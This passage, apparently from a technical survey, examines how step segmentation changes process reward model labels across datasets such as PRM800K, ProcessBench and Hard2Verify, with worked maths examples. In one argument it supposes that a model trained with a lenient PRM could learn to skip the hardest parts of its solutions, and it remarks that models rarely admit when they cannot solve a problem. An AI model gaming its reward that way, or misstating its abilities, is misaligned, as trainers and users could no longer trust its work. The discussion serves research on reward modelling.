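Projects with larger units have differed on which reading to use. In DeltaBench, He and colleagues ask whether a section contains any errors, which favours the literal reading. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wanted to give credit for later repairs. They trained a reward model on pairs of neighbouring PRM800K steps as well as on single steps, and labelled a pair positive when a negative step came before a positive one. But the rule uses only the two labels, without checking that the second step repairs the first. A sound step about something else would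 also make the pair positive, and the pair's label would hide the uncorrected error.

A word such as "Wait" is weak evidence that a correction follows, so there is good reason to check whether one does. He and colleagues found that about 67.8% of the reflections in their long solutions were useless, in that they did not lead to the right answer. The share may well be lower today, since they selected solutions that were likely to contain errors and used models from early 2025 or before.

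Another solution in Yang and colleagues' appendix is for a problem with a chord AB, a 120° arc between its ends, and a point C on that arc. The solution first gives the angle ACB as 60°, then as not necessarily 60°, and finally as 60° again. The angle is actually 120°, half of the 240° arc on the far side of the chord. If each sentence is a step, the passage contains a correct step between wrong ones, but if the whole passage is one step, that step is wrong.

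Whether a correction can influence a label also depends on how much text the judge sees. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a set-up in which a model judges physics solutions one step at a time, with later steps hidden. In this set-up, the judge sees a correction before judging the slip only if both are in the same step.

Corrections also affect rollout labels, since a sampled continuation may repair a wrong step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for continuations that reach the right answer by explicitly revising or negating an earlier step, and filters out these successes before calculating the labels.

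Under the "steps so far" rule, a solution stays wrong once it contains an error, so corrections earn no credit. Jia and colleagues accept this limitation and restrict their main argument to reasoning without reflection or backtracking. For other reasoning, they sketch a graph in which each result is judged against the results it was inferred from. This would make the order of the text less important, though someone would still have to decide how much text makes up one result.

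### Where an error starts and where it shows

The error in the 20! solution starts in the third line. A reader who skipped the arithmetic there could still notice a problem in the last line, 13 lines later, because 320,000 is larger than 200,000 and cannot be a factor of it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, treat finding the origin of an error and finding the point where it becomes visible as separate tasks. Their method, PRO, checks each step twice. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the accepted earlier text support the step. The outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. A forward-only verifier uses just the incoming check and reports the first step that fails, so it can't distinguish two solutions that pass every incoming check but differ in whether a step supports what follows.

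A failed check shows only where an error becomes visible. To find its origin, PRO shortlists up to five steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. It then ranks the candidates.

In the paper's medical example, a solution explains how a boy with recent-onset diabetes lost his insulin-producing cells. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 are plausible, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a forward-only verifier, picked step 5 as the first error, while PRO picked step 2, which matches the label. The mistake in step 5 doesn't obviously follow from the claim in step 2, so these may be two separate errors rather than one that spread.

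The results suggest that the distinction matters more for some kinds of solution than others. On grade-school problems from ProcessBench, using Qwen2.5-32B, PRO and GoV each found the exact first error in 68.1% of faulty solutions. On medical solutions with inserted errors, PRO found it in 40.0% and GoV in 27.6%. But PRO also accepted fewer of the error-free medical solutions (71.1% against 81.8%), so part of its advantage may come from flagging errors more often. In an artificial addition task, run with a Llama model, the two methods performed about equally on the smallest problems, but on the largest PRO scored 56.5% and GoV 46.6%. This fits the idea that errors propagate further in longer solutions.

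Coarser steps leave fewer steps between the origin of an error and the place where it becomes visible. In the 20! solution, the origin and the visible error have indices 2 and 15 under the line cut, and 0 and 3 under the four-unit cut. Two annotators who chose different places would still disagree. Their labels would match only if the whole solution were one step, and that label would not show where the error is.

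Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Very small units can lose the context needed to trace a cause, while large ones make its position less precise. PRO therefore starts with larger steps and divides them only where the incoming check passes and the outgoing check fails. Removing this division lowered the share of first errors found on the grade-school problems from 68.1% to 50.7%, but removing the outgoing check and the ranking as well raised it to 56.3%. The parts evidently depend on one another, so the drop does not measure the value of smaller steps by themselves.

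An explicit labelling rule can separate an original error from its consequences without changing the steps. *STEPS* prompts the model to identify root causes and leave out mistakes that merely follow from them. *AudioProcessBench* labels the later steps too, but gives each one the error type of its root cause. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which labels factual errors, judges each step independently, so a step that repeats a false claim is also wrong, but a step is not wrong just because an earlier one was.

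Even with a clear rule, a judge can choose a step near the right one, and how the solution is divided into steps determines whether this counts as a miss. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) measured how far models' wrong predictions were from the true first error. In a dataset whose solutions have a median of 5 steps, between 45% and 60% were within one step. In PRM800K, with a median of 12 steps, about 25% were within one step and nearly 50% within two. The paper concludes that the predictions remain close. They were closer than random guesses would be, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. If errors are equally likely at every position, a random wrong guess in a 5-step solution is within one step 40% of the time. In a 12-step solution, it is within one step 17% of the time and within two steps 32% of the time.

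Joining the PRM800K steps in pairs would put about half of the predictions that were off by one step into the pair that contains the first error. Roughly one miss in eight would then count as a hit, although the models would be no better at finding errors.

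## Deciding whether a step that skips work is wrong

A step that skips work is harder to label than one that contains a false equation, because the annotator has no written error to point to.

The solution about 200,000 and 20! counts the factors of 2 in 20! over three lines. The first line counts 10 multiples of 2 up to 20. The second counts 5 multiples of 4, 2 of 8 and 1 of 16. The third adds these to get 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18. Joining the three lines produces a merged step, which contains several inferences, all written out. If a model wrote only "20! has exactly 18 factors of 2", that would be a compressed step, which states a result but omits some of the inferences behind it.

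Resegmenting can split the merged step back into three, but it can't split the compressed step, because the counts are not in the text. If the model omits the multiple of 16 and gets 17, the merged step shows a sum with a missing term, while the compressed step shows only a wrong number. The annotator can reject the compressed step but cannot tell which inference failed.

Segmentation can also make an explained result look unexplained. Suppose a solution states the result first: "20! has exactly 18 factors of 2. There are 10 multiples of 2, 5 of 4, 2 of 8 and 1 of 16." The result is fully supported if both sentences form one step, but if each sentence is its own step, the support comes only in the second. An annotator who sees the whole solution can look ahead, but the labelling rule has to allow it. Pandit and colleagues ask whether a step follows from the problem and the previous steps,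 which leaves it unclear how to treat support that comes afterwards. Mathematicians often state a claim before proving it, so this problem could be common when steps are short.

### The line that bears a missing case

Lightman and colleagues published the full instructions for the second phase of PRM800K along with the data. The instructions call the three labels Great, Okay and Bad, which correspond to positive, neutral and negative. One of their examples is a faulty solution of *x*² + *x* = 0:

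1. The equation is equivalent to *x*(*x* + 1) = 0.
2. If *x* is not 0, we can divide by *x* to get *x* + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: *x* = −1.

The equation has two solutions, 0 and −1, but this answer omits 0. Step 1 is Great. Step 2 is also Great because nothing in it is false, or perhaps Okay because it leaves unclear what happens when *x* is 0. Step 3 is Bad because the answer never covers that case.

The line after step 2 could still have dealt with *x* = 0. Unlike a false equation, a missing case becomes an error only when the final answer is given without it. This is a good reason to put the fault on the answer, but the first-error index then depends on which lines share a step with the answer.

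| Cut | Steps | Step that bears the missing case | Index, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per line | 3 | The answer | 2 |
| Lines 1 and 2 joined | 2 | The answer | 1 |
| Lines 2 and 3 joined | 2 | The division and the answer | 1 |
| All lines joined | 1 | The whole solution | 0 |

When all the lines are joined into one step, the label Bad also covers a correct factorisation and a correct division, because under the instructions one incorrect statement makes the whole step Bad.

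Removing the words "If *x* is not 0" would make Step 2 an invalid inference, because it would divide by *x* without excluding 0. The index of the fault would then drop from 2 to 1 in the three-step version but stay at 0 in the one-step version.

The instructions also give a version for proofs, in which the last step observes that −1 is an integer and declares the proof finished. The step is labeled Bad because it leaves out the case *x* = 0, even though that case also gives an integer. Its only false claim is that the proof is complete, and adding a remark about the missing case makes the whole solution good.

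Hard2Verify has a similar rule for missing cases, which puts the fault on the last step or on the step that states an intermediate result. In Pandit and colleagues' example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only integers in the positive case. The annotator marks the step containing the conclusion of the positive case as wrong, along with any later steps that depend on it. The argument about integers can therefore keep its "correct" label only if the conclusion is in a separate step.

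### Thirty seconds, without paper

A compressed step can also be true and leave out only the working. PRM800K's instructions judge such steps by how easily a reader can check them. A Great step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, or somewhat longer if the annotator is rusty in that area of mathematics. Annotators may use a calculator for simple calculations and may look up a theorem, such as a trigonometric identity, if a quick search finds it. If they feel they need paper and pencil, they should mark the step Bad because the model didn't explain it well enough.

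A true step can therefore be labeled Bad. The annotator cannot use the neutral label as a compromise, because Lightman and colleagues require neutral steps to be easy to verify too. The instructions do allow some discretion, since they describe the line between Okay and Bad as one that can be fuzzy and provide an "Unsure" option for steps that fit none of the descriptions.

The 30-second allowance seems roughly in line with how annotators worked, at least in the 20! example, where seven ratings took 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds each, including the time to read the problem. The allowance covers the whole step, so a long merged step might exceed it even if each inference is easy.

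Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the correct final answer but withheld reference solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one approach. An annotator facing a compressed step therefore has to reconstruct the missing work alone. The exception is the last step, where the annotator already knows whether the answer is right. The instructions require a final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning as well as be correct, so that annotators don't accept an unexplained answer just because it is right.

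*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test for subjects outside mathematics. It labels steps in solutions to college-level multiple-choice questions as GOOD, OK or BAD, across 14 subjects including law and history. A BAD step may be false, irrelevant, a dead end, or so poorly explained that confirming it takes significant effort. This version of the test gives no time limit and doesn't mention paper.

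The annotator was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so a test based on seconds or pencil use would have been little help. The model had to estimate how much effort a step would take for a reader the prompt doesn't describe. A person applying the PRM800K test can instead try to check the step and notice how long it takes.

Zeng and colleagues reviewed 90 of the labelled solutions by hand. They agreed with the model on 83% of those it had passed and 70% of those it had flagged. When they removed both the definitions of the labels and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement on the same two groups fell to 7% and 62%. The model needed at least one of the two, but the test doesn't separate their effects or isolate the effect of the verifiability criterion. The model returned only the position of the first BAD step. Of the 84,098 solutions in the training data, 47,163 have such a step,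 but the labels don't distinguish steps that are false from steps that are just hard to verify. PRM800K's −1 rating has the same limitation.

### Steps that are too small

The PRM800K instructions also contain an example in which very small steps lose their positive labels. The problem is to find the last digit of 2<sup>10000</sup>, and the solution begins by listing powers of 2, one per line:

2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8, 2⁴ = 16, 2⁵ = 32, and so on up to 2⁹ = 512.

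The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the pattern 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is 6. Each early line in a list of powers helps the reader see the pattern, so it can be rated Great. If the list goes on too long, the extra lines only delay the observation that the digits repeat, and the annotator should switch to Okay. According to the instructions, the switch might reasonably come anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

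Suppose an annotator switches from Great to Okay (neutral) at 2⁷, so that six of the nine lines are labeled Great and three Okay. If the segmentation puts the whole list in one step, that step would probably be labeled Great because it shows two full cycles of the pattern. The three neutral labels disappear, although the text is the same and every line is true.

If neutral steps count as positive, as in Lightman and colleagues' main results, neither version has an error. If they count as negative, the nine-line version has its first error at index 6 (counting from 0), while the joined version has none. The index also depends on the annotator's patience, because switching to neutral at 2⁶ would make it 5.

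In the first phase of PRM800K, annotators rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. In the second phase, they generated whole solutions in advance.

A compressed version of the same argument might read "The last digits of powers of 2 repeat every four, so 2<sup>10000</sup> ends in 6." It leaves out both the list and the division of 10,000 by 4, but most annotators could check it in a few seconds, so it should be labeled Great. Under these instructions, then, leaving out work is a fault only when the reader has too much to fill in.

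### Validity and support

ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) uses a different test. One of its four kinds of error, the completeness error, covers missing conditions, constraints or necessary justifications "that affect the solution's validity". A compressed step therefore isn't wrong just because its result takes ten minutes to check, since the solution can still be valid. But if the missing justification is the main difficulty of the problem, an expert could reasonably say that the solution is invalid without it.

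Zheng and colleagues relied on annotators' own expertise to decide whether a step that skips work is wrong, and did not ask them to record the type of error. As with PRM800K, the labels therefore don't show how many of the errors are omissions. The benchmark may also contain fewer disputed omissions than ordinary model output, because Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution when they could not get three out of five annotators to agree on it. Annotators could easily disagree about how much justification is necessary.

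The annotators all had doctoral-level mathematical expertise, but they still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. When a step skips work, a reference solution could make annotators more likely to accept it, by quickly confirming a result the model did not derive, or less likely to, by showing how much work the model skipped.

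Hard2Verify has the strictest wording of these datasets. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a statement that X follows from Y if Y lacks sufficient justification. Their instructions also count an unfounded logical leap as an error and require annotators to check that the conditions of any cited theorem hold.

Yet the instructions are more lenient towards one common form of compression. A model may prove the first case in full and then write only that the second case follows by a similar argument. Pandit and colleagues call this "hand-wavy", but they don't tell annotators to reject it. Annotators must check that the first argument carries over, which implies that the step is correct if it does.

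The first round of annotation took an average of 90 minutes per solution. At 9.3 steps per solution, that is nearly 10 minutes per step, about 20 times PRM800K's allowance. Annotators also had reference solutions, mathematical software, the internet and language models. With these, they could confirm many steps that a PRM800K annotator would have to mark Bad.

Pandit and colleagues describe two steps that human annotators rejected and a language model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly certain sequences of numbers spread out. The annotators objected that the proof missed a case and that it should have specified an estimate and the choice of *n*. The objection about the estimate and *n* concerns only compression, since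 it doesn't allege that anything is false. But the missing case was enough to make the step wrong, so we can't tell from this example whether the annotators would have rejected a step just for being terse.

Pandit and colleagues' filter against long, dense steps probably kept some of the hardest compressed steps from the annotators. The filter doesn't distinguish between merged steps, compressed steps and mixtures of the two. It also seems to have affected the three models unequally. Claude Sonnet 4, which used the most steps, kept 72 of its 80 solutions (90%), while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together kept 128 of 160 (80%). This difference would be expected if the filter mainly removed solutions with few steps. However, Pandit and colleagues don't report how many solutions they removed for each reason, and the reasons also included degenerate outputs.

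### Separating a gap from a false statement

One way to handle skipped work is to record missing justification separately from errors. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to sort every issue in a proof into two classes. A critical error breaks the chain of logic. It can be a miscalculation, such as 2 + 3 = 6, or a fallacy, such as concluding from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete or lacks rigor. After a critical error, the model skips everything that relies on it but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as other cases.

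"20! has exactly 18 factors of 2" could only be a justification gap, because it is true. A missing case can be either a critical error or a justification gap, depending on what the problem asks for. When the problem asks for all solutions of *x*² + *x* = 0, the answer *x* = −1 is false, so losing the other case is a critical error. In the proof version, where the missing case also gives an integer, the same omission looks more like a justification gap.

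*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) limits how much a proof may leave out. Its 13 judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, labelled 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The prompt for model judges details the limits. A proof is correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, and it loses about one point, or none, for skipping a step that follows without much reasoning or manual work. But a proof is incorrect if it calls a step trivial when the step is not immediately obvious, or if it omits heavy algebra, even when it outlines the method.

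The judge should be this strict because the models were instructed not to skip computation steps, and to say so if they could not prove an intermediate result. If a model skips a non-obvious step anyway, the judge should assume that the model cannot derive it.

A points system is hard to turn into step labels. If each small omission costs one point, a proof with two omissions earns 5 points and is correct, while a proof with three earns 4 and is incorrect. No single omission is serious enough to fail the proof, so there is no obvious first error. Moving the step boundaries also can change the step labels, though it doesn't affect the deductions. An annotator who would accept three small omissions in separate steps might reject a single step that contained all three.

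Some evidence suggests that written limits help. Dekoninck and colleagues refined theirs during a pilot of about 300 proofs and had a second judge grade about a tenth of all proofs. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The judges were grading whole proofs and had already discussed the edge cases with the project team, so this result may not hold for step labels.

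A separate category can hide serious errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions on which an automatic grader, ProofGrader, had repeatedly differed from experts by at least two points. One recurring mistake was treating a fatal flaw as missing justification. In these cases, the proof depended on a false general claim or a reduction that didn't work, but the grader still gave partial credit for the rest.

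*QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares model graders with human experts on university-level proofs, found that the model graders were similarly lenient about missing assumptions. In one graph problem, the proof needed to assume that the graph was connected. A human expert gave only half marks to proofs that didn't state this assumption, while the model graders deducted too little. A label with only two values could not record the expert's judgment that these proofs deserved partial credit. Both papers studied model graders, so they don't show that human annotators would misuse the category in the same way.

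### Testing both views on one step

The earlier step "20! has exactly 18 factors of 2" is true but shows no working. One view is that it is faulty because the solution doesn't give the reader enough to check it. The other is that it is correct but terse.

One argument for calling such a step faulty is that a written solution should show how its results were derived, and a bare number gives no evidence that the model derived it. The model's confidence is a poor substitute, since Dekoninck and colleagues note that models rarely acknowledge when they cannot solve a problem. Accepting skipped work could also affect training. If a PRM scores unexplained results as correct and supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a model could learn to skip the hardest parts of its solutions, where mistakes are most likely. Lightman and colleagues value step labels partly because they encourage models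 to follow reasoning that people endorse, which requires that people can see the reasoning.

The argument for labelling the step correct is that nothing in it needs correcting. Every solution leaves something out, and even the three-line version omits the reason multiples of 4 have to be counted again, so an omission alone can't make a step wrong. Labelling the step wrong would also train a PRM to give the same low score to a false count and to a true count without working.

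Each view has a problem with this step. If the step is judged by whether a reader can check it, the label depends on the reader. Someone who knows the standard method adds 10, 5, 2 and 1 in their head and accepts the step within seconds. Someone who doesn't know it has to count the factors of 2 in each even number up to 20, probably on paper, and under the PRM800K instructions would mark the step Bad unless a quick search turned up the method. The label shouldn't depend on the reader if the step is judged by whether it is true, but somebody still has to establish that the number is 18. That requires annotators with enough knowledge and time, as in Hard2Verify. Otherwise, they will end up trusting the model.

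The table gives the likely verdict on this step under each rule. These verdicts are inferences from the wording of the rules, since none of the projects labelled this sentence.

| Rule | Reader who knows the method | Reader who does not |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, second phase | Great | Bad, unless a quick search finds the method |
| ProcessBench | Correct, unless the missing work is essential to the solution | The same, but slower to decide |
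| Hard2Verify | Correct, unless the annotator considers it an unfounded leap | The same, after a longer check |
| Open Proof Corpus, prompt for model judges | No deduction or a small one | A small deduction, or incorrect if the step does not seem obvious |
| Critical error or justification gap | No issue, or a gap | A gap |

Whether a step can skip work also depends on the problem. Since 200,000 is 2⁶·5⁵, the greatest common factor can contain at most six 2s. Any count of six or more would give the same answer, and the reference solution in PRM800K uses only the fact that 20! has more than six factors of 2. The missing working therefore doesn't affect whether the solution is valid, which is the test in ProcessBench. If the problem had been to find the highest power of 2 that divides 20!, the same sentence would be the entire solution, and the missing working would be everything the reader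 needed to see.

The purpose of the labels can settle any remaining doubt. Someone measuring how often models make false statements should count the step as correct, because otherwise terse models will seem to make more mistakes than they do. Someone training a model to write solutions that people can check, or grading an exam that requires proofs, has good reason to count the skipped work as a fault. Rollout labeling is automatically lenient, because each sampled continuation starts with the number 18 already in place, so the missing work does not lower its chance of reaching the right answer.

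A project that doesn't yet know how people will use its labels can record unexplained steps separately from false ones and let users decide whether to count them as wrong. Lightman and colleagues similarly kept the neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. But they told labelers to mark true steps that are hard to verify as Bad, the same label they used for false steps, so separating the two now would require rereading the steps.

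## Reusing labels after the text has been cut again

Labelling solutions by hand is slow, so researchers who want larger or smaller steps may prefer to re-cut solutions that are already labelled. Joining steps preserves most labels, but dividing a wrong step usually means that someone has to read it again.

### Merging steps

A merged step is usually labeled wrong if any of its parts is wrong, and correct otherwise. Multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning that labels groups of items, uses the same rule. Jia and colleagues follow it when they label a prefix by whether it contains an error.

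Under this rule, the first-error index can also be converted. If a project joins steps in groups of *k*, starting from the first, and the first wrong step had index *i*, counting from 0, then the first wrong merged step has index *i*/*k*, rounded down. In the solution about 200,000 and 20!, the false equation is at index 2, and joining the lines in pairs moves it to index 1. This calculation needs only the old index, so it also works for datasets that have no labels after the first error.

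Merging usually raises the share of wrong steps. Suppose each clause is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A step of *k* clauses is correct only if all *k* are correct, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the share of wrong steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 5% of clauses are wrong, the share of wrong steps is 5% with one clause per step, 9.75% with two and 18.5% with four. The number of wrong steps falls slightly, from an average of 5 in a text of 100 one-clause steps to about 4.6 when the same text is cut into 25 steps of four clauses.

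Errors in real solutions are not independent, because later steps use earlier results. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a five-step solution to a problem that asks for the largest *c* for which −2 is in the range of *x*² + 3*x* + *c*. Step 3 gives the function's minimum as *c* − 4.5 instead of *c* − 2.25, and steps 3, 4 and 5 are all labelled wrong. Joining steps 1 and 2, and steps 3 and 4, raises the share of wrong steps from 60% to 67%. If errors were independent, the expected share after joining would be 76%.

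Labels that stop at the first error have the opposite effect, because each solution has at most one step labelled wrong. If the last of eight labelled steps is wrong, the share of wrong steps is 12.5%. Joining the steps in pairs raises it to 25%, and joining them in groups of four raises it to 50%, while the formula gives 23% and 41%.

Problem difficulty also affects the share of wrong steps. If half the solutions have no errors and the other half have a clause error rate of 10%, the average is still 5%, but 17.2% of four-clause steps are wrong, compared with 18.5% when every solution has a 5% rate.

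Without assuming that clause errors are independent, we can only give a range for the share of merged steps that are wrong. Each wrong clause can make at most one merged step wrong, and there are *k* times fewer steps than clauses, so the share is at most *kp*. It is also at least *p*. For *p* = 5% and four clauses per step, the share is between 5% and 20%.

### Where the merging rule fails

A merged step can contain both an error and its retraction, as in the solution about runners' speeds. Such a step counts as wrong under the merging rule, but an annotator who judged it by its result would call it correct.

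With three-way labels, it is safer to merge steps before converting neutral labels to negative ones. Under Lightman and colleagues' definitions, a neutral step joined to a positive one should make a positive step. If the neutral label has already been converted, the merged step becomes negative even though neither part contains a mistake. When merging comes first, the merged step is negative if any part is negative, otherwise positive if any part is positive, and neutral if every part is neutral.

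PRM800K's 30-second limit on checking a step can also make the merging rule fail. Three correct steps that take 15 seconds each to check are within the limit, but the merged step takes 45 seconds. The merging rule still labels it "correct", while an annotator who applied the limit strictly could not rate it Great and might even choose Bad. The limit is approximate, and many annotators would probably accept 45 seconds, but they would be less likely to accept the 150 seconds needed for ten such steps.

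Merging can also remove a fault. Suppose an annotator marks "20! has exactly 18 factors of 2" as Bad because it shows no working, but the next line gives the counts. Once the two lines are merged, the step includes the working, but the rule still labels it wrong.

All these exceptions follow from the wording of labelling instructions. How often they occur in real datasets is unknown.

### Splitting steps

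If a step is correct under the merging rule, none of its parts is wrong, so each piece can keep the label "correct" when the step is split. This reasoning fails when the split separates a claim from its assumption or its working. A "positive" label transfers less reliably, because one of the pieces may be a set-up phrase that would be neutral by itself.

A "wrong" label on a unit means only that at least one piece of it is wrong. When the 20! solution is cut into four units, the first unit contains two planning lines and the line with the false equation. If someone split this unit into its three lines knowing only that it was labelled "wrong", seven patterns of correct and wrong lines would be possible, and the first-error index could be 0, 1 or 2. They would have to judge the text again to find out which pattern applies.

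Copying the old label to every piece avoids relabeling but produces many false labels. In the example above, errors occur independently in 5% of clauses, and each step has four clauses. About 18.5% of the steps are wrong, so after copying, about 18.5% of the clauses are labeled "wrong", although nearly three-quarters of those clauses are correct.

If the earlier "correct" labels can be trusted, an annotator can find the new first-error index by rereading only the first wrong step of each faulty solution. A full set of labels requires rereading every step marked wrong. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps wrong, so someone would have to reread 42% of the steps. DeltaBench needs less rereading because its annotators recorded the paragraph where the first error in each faulty section occurs.

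### What a rollout label tests

Rollout labels behave differently from human labels when the boundaries move. The procedure in *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has four stages:

1. Keep the problem and the solution up to the end of the step.
2. Have a model write *N* continuations from that point, each with a final answer.
3. Compare each answer with the known correct one.
4. Convert the results into a label. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeded and 0 if none did, while a soft label is the share that succeeded.

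If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends the hard label for projects that have to rely on rollouts, and warns that estimates from 8 continuations vary a lot. If the true chance of success is 50%, a soft label from 8 continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. If the true chance is 5%, at least one of the 8 continuations will still succeed about a third of the time, which makes the hard label 1. Two runs can therefore give different labels at the same boundary.

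This procedure tests the solution at each step boundary, and the result does not depend on where the step began. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* accordingly treats the reward as a property of the whole prefix and places a marker after each step, where the PRM gives its score. Merging steps removes the tests at the boundaries between them and leaves the others unchanged, so the merged step takes the label of its last part. Splitting a step requires new continuations from the new boundary, but the old ones remain valid.

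Suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed before a slip, 2 succeed just after it, and 12 succeed once the solution has corrected it. With a step boundary right after the slip, the soft labels fall from 0.75 to 0.125 and then return to 0.75. If the slip and its correction are in one step, the soft label is 0.75 both before and after that step, so the labels don't show the error. The hard labels don't show it with either segmentation, because two continuations recovered from the slip.

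The same weakness makes it unsafe to copy a step's good rollout label to its earlier pieces when the step is split. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) criticises the common assumption that one successful continuation shows that every earlier step is correct.

The last-part rule no longer works for rollout labels that compare two points, such as Xiong and colleagues' ratio, which divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. They chose a threshold of 0.8 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Suppose 14 of 16 continuations succeed before two steps, 12 after the first and 10 after the second. The ratios are 0.86 and 0.83, so both steps are labeled good. The merged step has a ratio of 10/14, or 0.71, so it is labeled bad. It would be labeled good with the threshold of 0.7 that Xiong and colleagues chose for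 their 7-billion-parameter model.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* also uses a ratio, but divides by the success rate from the problem alone. This denominator is the same for every step, so removing a boundary does not change the labels at the others. A project can recompute either kind of ratio after merging steps if it saved its success counts, but not if it saved only "good" and "bad" labels.

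Rollout labels are also a poor substitute for human labels when the step boundaries are the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K, using seven models to write the continuations. The labels matched on 61–67% of steps. Discounting continuations that succeeded by correcting the step raised agreement to 67–71%. Segmentation may therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement between a dataset with rollout labels and one with human labels.

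### Methods that merge labelled steps

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists two methods that merge neighbouring steps to make training data for process reward models. Neither uses the rule that a merged step is wrong if any of its parts is wrong.

In *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) observed that models often write several correct steps in a row that add no new information. They join every *C* consecutive steps, without detecting which ones are redundant, and give each merged step the label of the last original step in it. They repeat this with smaller values of *C* down to 1. The PRM trains on the largest steps first and scores single steps when it is used.

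Their example has seven steps, and steps 4 and 7 are wrong. The table shows both merging rules applied to it, assuming that any steps left over at the end form a shorter step.

| *C* | Merged steps | Label of the last part | Wrong if any part is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7 | correct, wrong, correct, wrong | correct, wrong, correct, wrong |
| 3 | 1–3, 4–6, 7 | correct, correct, wrong | correct, wrong, wrong |
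| 4 | 1–4, 5–7 | wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong |

The rules differ only when *C* is 3, because only then does an error fall before the end of a merged step that finishes with a correct part. (The paper once marks steps 1–4 with a plus sign, but this looks like a misprint, since the same sentence calls them a negative sample.)

Hu and colleagues took the last-part rule from Math-Shepherd, where it suits the rollout labels, and applied it to the human labels in PRM800K. This probably does less harm than it might seem, because labelling for most of PRM800K ended at the first negative step. That step is therefore the last one with a label, and the two rules give the same label. Their results would differ more often on a dataset such as Hard2Verify, where annotators labelled every step.

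With *C* = 2, the method raised the average accuracy of the selected answers by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points in all 12 comparisons. Larger steps (*C* = 4) were less reliable, and one of the three training objectives did worse on a set of 500 MATH problems than without merging.

The second method is the hierarchical reward model of Wang and colleagues, which trains on pairs of neighbouring steps as well as single ones. The full labelling rule for pairs is:

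| First step | Second step | Merged step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | Neutral or negative | Negative |
| Neutral or negative | Positive | Positive |
| Neutral or negative | Neutral or negative | Negative |

The merged label depends only on the second step, so this is the last-part rule again, with neutral counted as negative. Wang and colleagues made a pair of neutral steps negative to penalise reasoning that makes no progress. But the table also gives a negative label to a positive step followed by a neutral one. For example, in the list of powers of 2 from PRM800K's instructions, an annotator might rate 2⁶ = 64 Great and 2⁷ = 128 Okay, and this rule would merge the two true equations into one negative step.

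The data may also contain few of the repairs the rule was meant to reward. Wang and colleagues used the first phase of PRM800K, where each solution continued from a positive or neutral step, so most merged steps in the third row of the table may begin with a neutral step and contain no error.

Wang and colleagues merge only two steps at a time because longer merged steps are hard to label consistently. With three possible labels per step, two steps can be labeled in 9 ways and four steps in 81.

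In the main test, a model wrote several candidates for each step and a reward model picked one. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with an ordinary PRM but rose from 72.2% to 80.0% with the hierarchical model. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test of about 90 problems, so small differences amount to only a few answers. The step boundaries also changed, from PRM800K's lines in training to the ends of displayed formulas in the test.

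Wang and colleagues also merged steps in a set of rollout-labelled solutions. Generating the labels had taken about 2,457 hours of GPU time, while the merging took about 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. On 500 MATH problems with 512 candidates, accuracy was 73.6% with the hierarchical model and 68.8% with the PRM. On grade-school problems, it was 92.6% and 91.8%, respectively.

These results suggest that merged steps can be useful training data. They don't show that the merged labels are right, because neither project had people label the merged steps or tried the any-wrong rule for comparison. Both methods also added training examples, which could explain some of the gains.

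### Changing the boundaries in ProcessBench

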